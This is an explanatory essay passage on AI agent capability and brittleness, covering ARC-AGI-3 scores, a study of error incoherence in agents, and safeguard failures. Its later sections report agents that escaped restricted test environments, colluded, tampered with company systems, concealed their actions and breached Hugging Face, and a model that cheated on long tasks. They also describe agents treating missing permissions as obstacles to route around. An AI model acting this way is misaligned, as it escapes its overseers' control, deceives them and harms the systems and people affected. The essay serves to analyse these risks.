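Part of the improvement came from letting the models remember more. The standard test setup discarded a model's private reasoning after each action and also dropped the oldest moves in long games. OpenAI found that keeping the reasoning, and summarising the history when it grew too long, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2's perfect score also came from the setup that preserves reasoning. So the early scores partly measured how well a model could play without keeping what it had learned.

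GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It kept notes in its own shorthand on the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the steps it planned. When it could also run code, it wrote a route finder for a maze game, added programs for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

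These notes and programs form an explicit world model outside the network. If an agent can build and test such a model as it goes, it matters less whether its network already contained a coherent map. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used a similar method with an openly available model on a single graphics card. The agent tried short series of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the ARC Prize competition's public leaderboard.

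Many models lack this ability. On the interactive games, Grok 4.7, released in September, scored 10.05%, and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 2.82%. Inkling 2 Small scored only 2.55%, although it solved 81.7% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

The games are also forgiving. The same action in the same state always has the same result, nothing changes while the player thinks, and a mistake usually wastes only a few actions. Some of the progress may come from training on similar material. The foundation suspects that developers' models had seen a lot of data resembling its two earlier benchmarks. Similar training for ARC-AGI-3 would make the type of game more familiar, though each private game would still be new. Still, the results are strong evidence that the best current agents can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world and reach a goal in it at least as efficiently as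 people do.

### Random errors and systematic ones

When an agent fails a long task, it may have consistently aimed at the wrong thing, or it may not have aimed consistently at anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate these cases by running the same model on the same task many times, usually at least 30. Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across runs, and variance is the part that changes:

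*error = bias² + variance*

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose two coding agents each pass an average of five out of ten automatic checks. The first always passes the same five, so its error is entirely bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The second passes each check in half of its runs. Its average squared error per check is 0.5, of which 0.25 is squared bias and 0.25 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

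The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on a mix of exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain part of this. But when the researchers compared runs on the same task, the longer runs were still much less consistent than the shorter ones, although they were about equally successful.

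Larger models were not reliably more consistent. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

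Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as expected. An agent usually can't do this, because it can't reset the world and try again. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

That forecast depends on the tasks they measured, which had clear targets and, they believe, training objectives without serious flaws. They worry that where an objective is flawed, bias will dominate as models improve. The CoinRun agent's error would count largely as bias, because the agent tends to run past the coin in the same way each time.

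An agent can behave inconsistently between runs and still pursue a goal within a single run. If it breaks a rule in one run out of 20 and then follows a careful plan to profit from it, a measure that compares runs will record mostly variance, even though anyone affected by that run would face a system pursuing a goal.

### Agents that got past their restrictions

In August 2026, OpenAI published a report on agents that had misbehaved during its internal tests. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026), some escaped from restricted test environments, worked with other agents and tampered with company systems, and some tried to conceal their actions. The misbehaviour culminated in a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Two independent research firms also published reports on the breach (Forlini,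 *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

These agents found ways past restrictions meant to contain them, which is direct evidence that unplanned situations do not reliably stop current agents. But the situations were only partly unfamiliar. Developers train agents extensively on software, and a computer often reports immediately whether a command worked, so software is one of the easiest places to recover from an error. The agents' persistence may not carry over to plans that depend on people or physical equipment.

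The published cases also can't show how often agents persist, because an agent that tries something and fails is less likely to appear in a report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from company publications, including 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR, which evaluates how well AI systems work on their own, warns that companies may have missed or withheld more severe incidents.

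Cheating also shows this persistence. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither number a robust measurement, but the gap shows that on many long tasks the model passed the test without doing the work as intended, producing results its developers would not have wanted.

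### Brittle plans and brittle safeguards

Brittleness can ruin useful tasks as well as harmful plans. In the earlier calculation, an agent with a 2% error rate and no way to correct itself fails 64% of 50-step tasks, whatever their purpose. With three independent attempts at a harmful plan of that length, its chance of succeeding at least once rises from 36% to 74%. A single error may be enough to cause an accident, for example if an agent deletes the wrong files while doing what its user asked.

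Good behaviour can be brittle too. Developers train agents to refuse harmful requests, respect permissions and ask before taking drastic steps, but they can only do this in a limited range of situations. An agent may learn something that matches the intended behaviour only in those situations, as the CoinRun agents did. Software that monitors agents can also have blind spots, as KataGo does.

Feedback from the environment corrects a faulty map better than it corrects a mistaken goal. If a taxi's map includes a street that doesn't exist, the error is exposed when the taxi tries to turn into it. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin still finds the end of the level where it expected it, and nothing in the level indicates that the coin was the goal. An agent that learns from its surroundings can therefore repair its map but keep a mistaken goal, unless people notice the mistake and correct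 it.

Better recovery could even weaken some safeguards. An agent trained to find another route when a street is closed may treat a missing permission the same way and try to get around it. Developers want the agent to stop when it lacks permission, so its training also has to teach it to distinguish the two cases.
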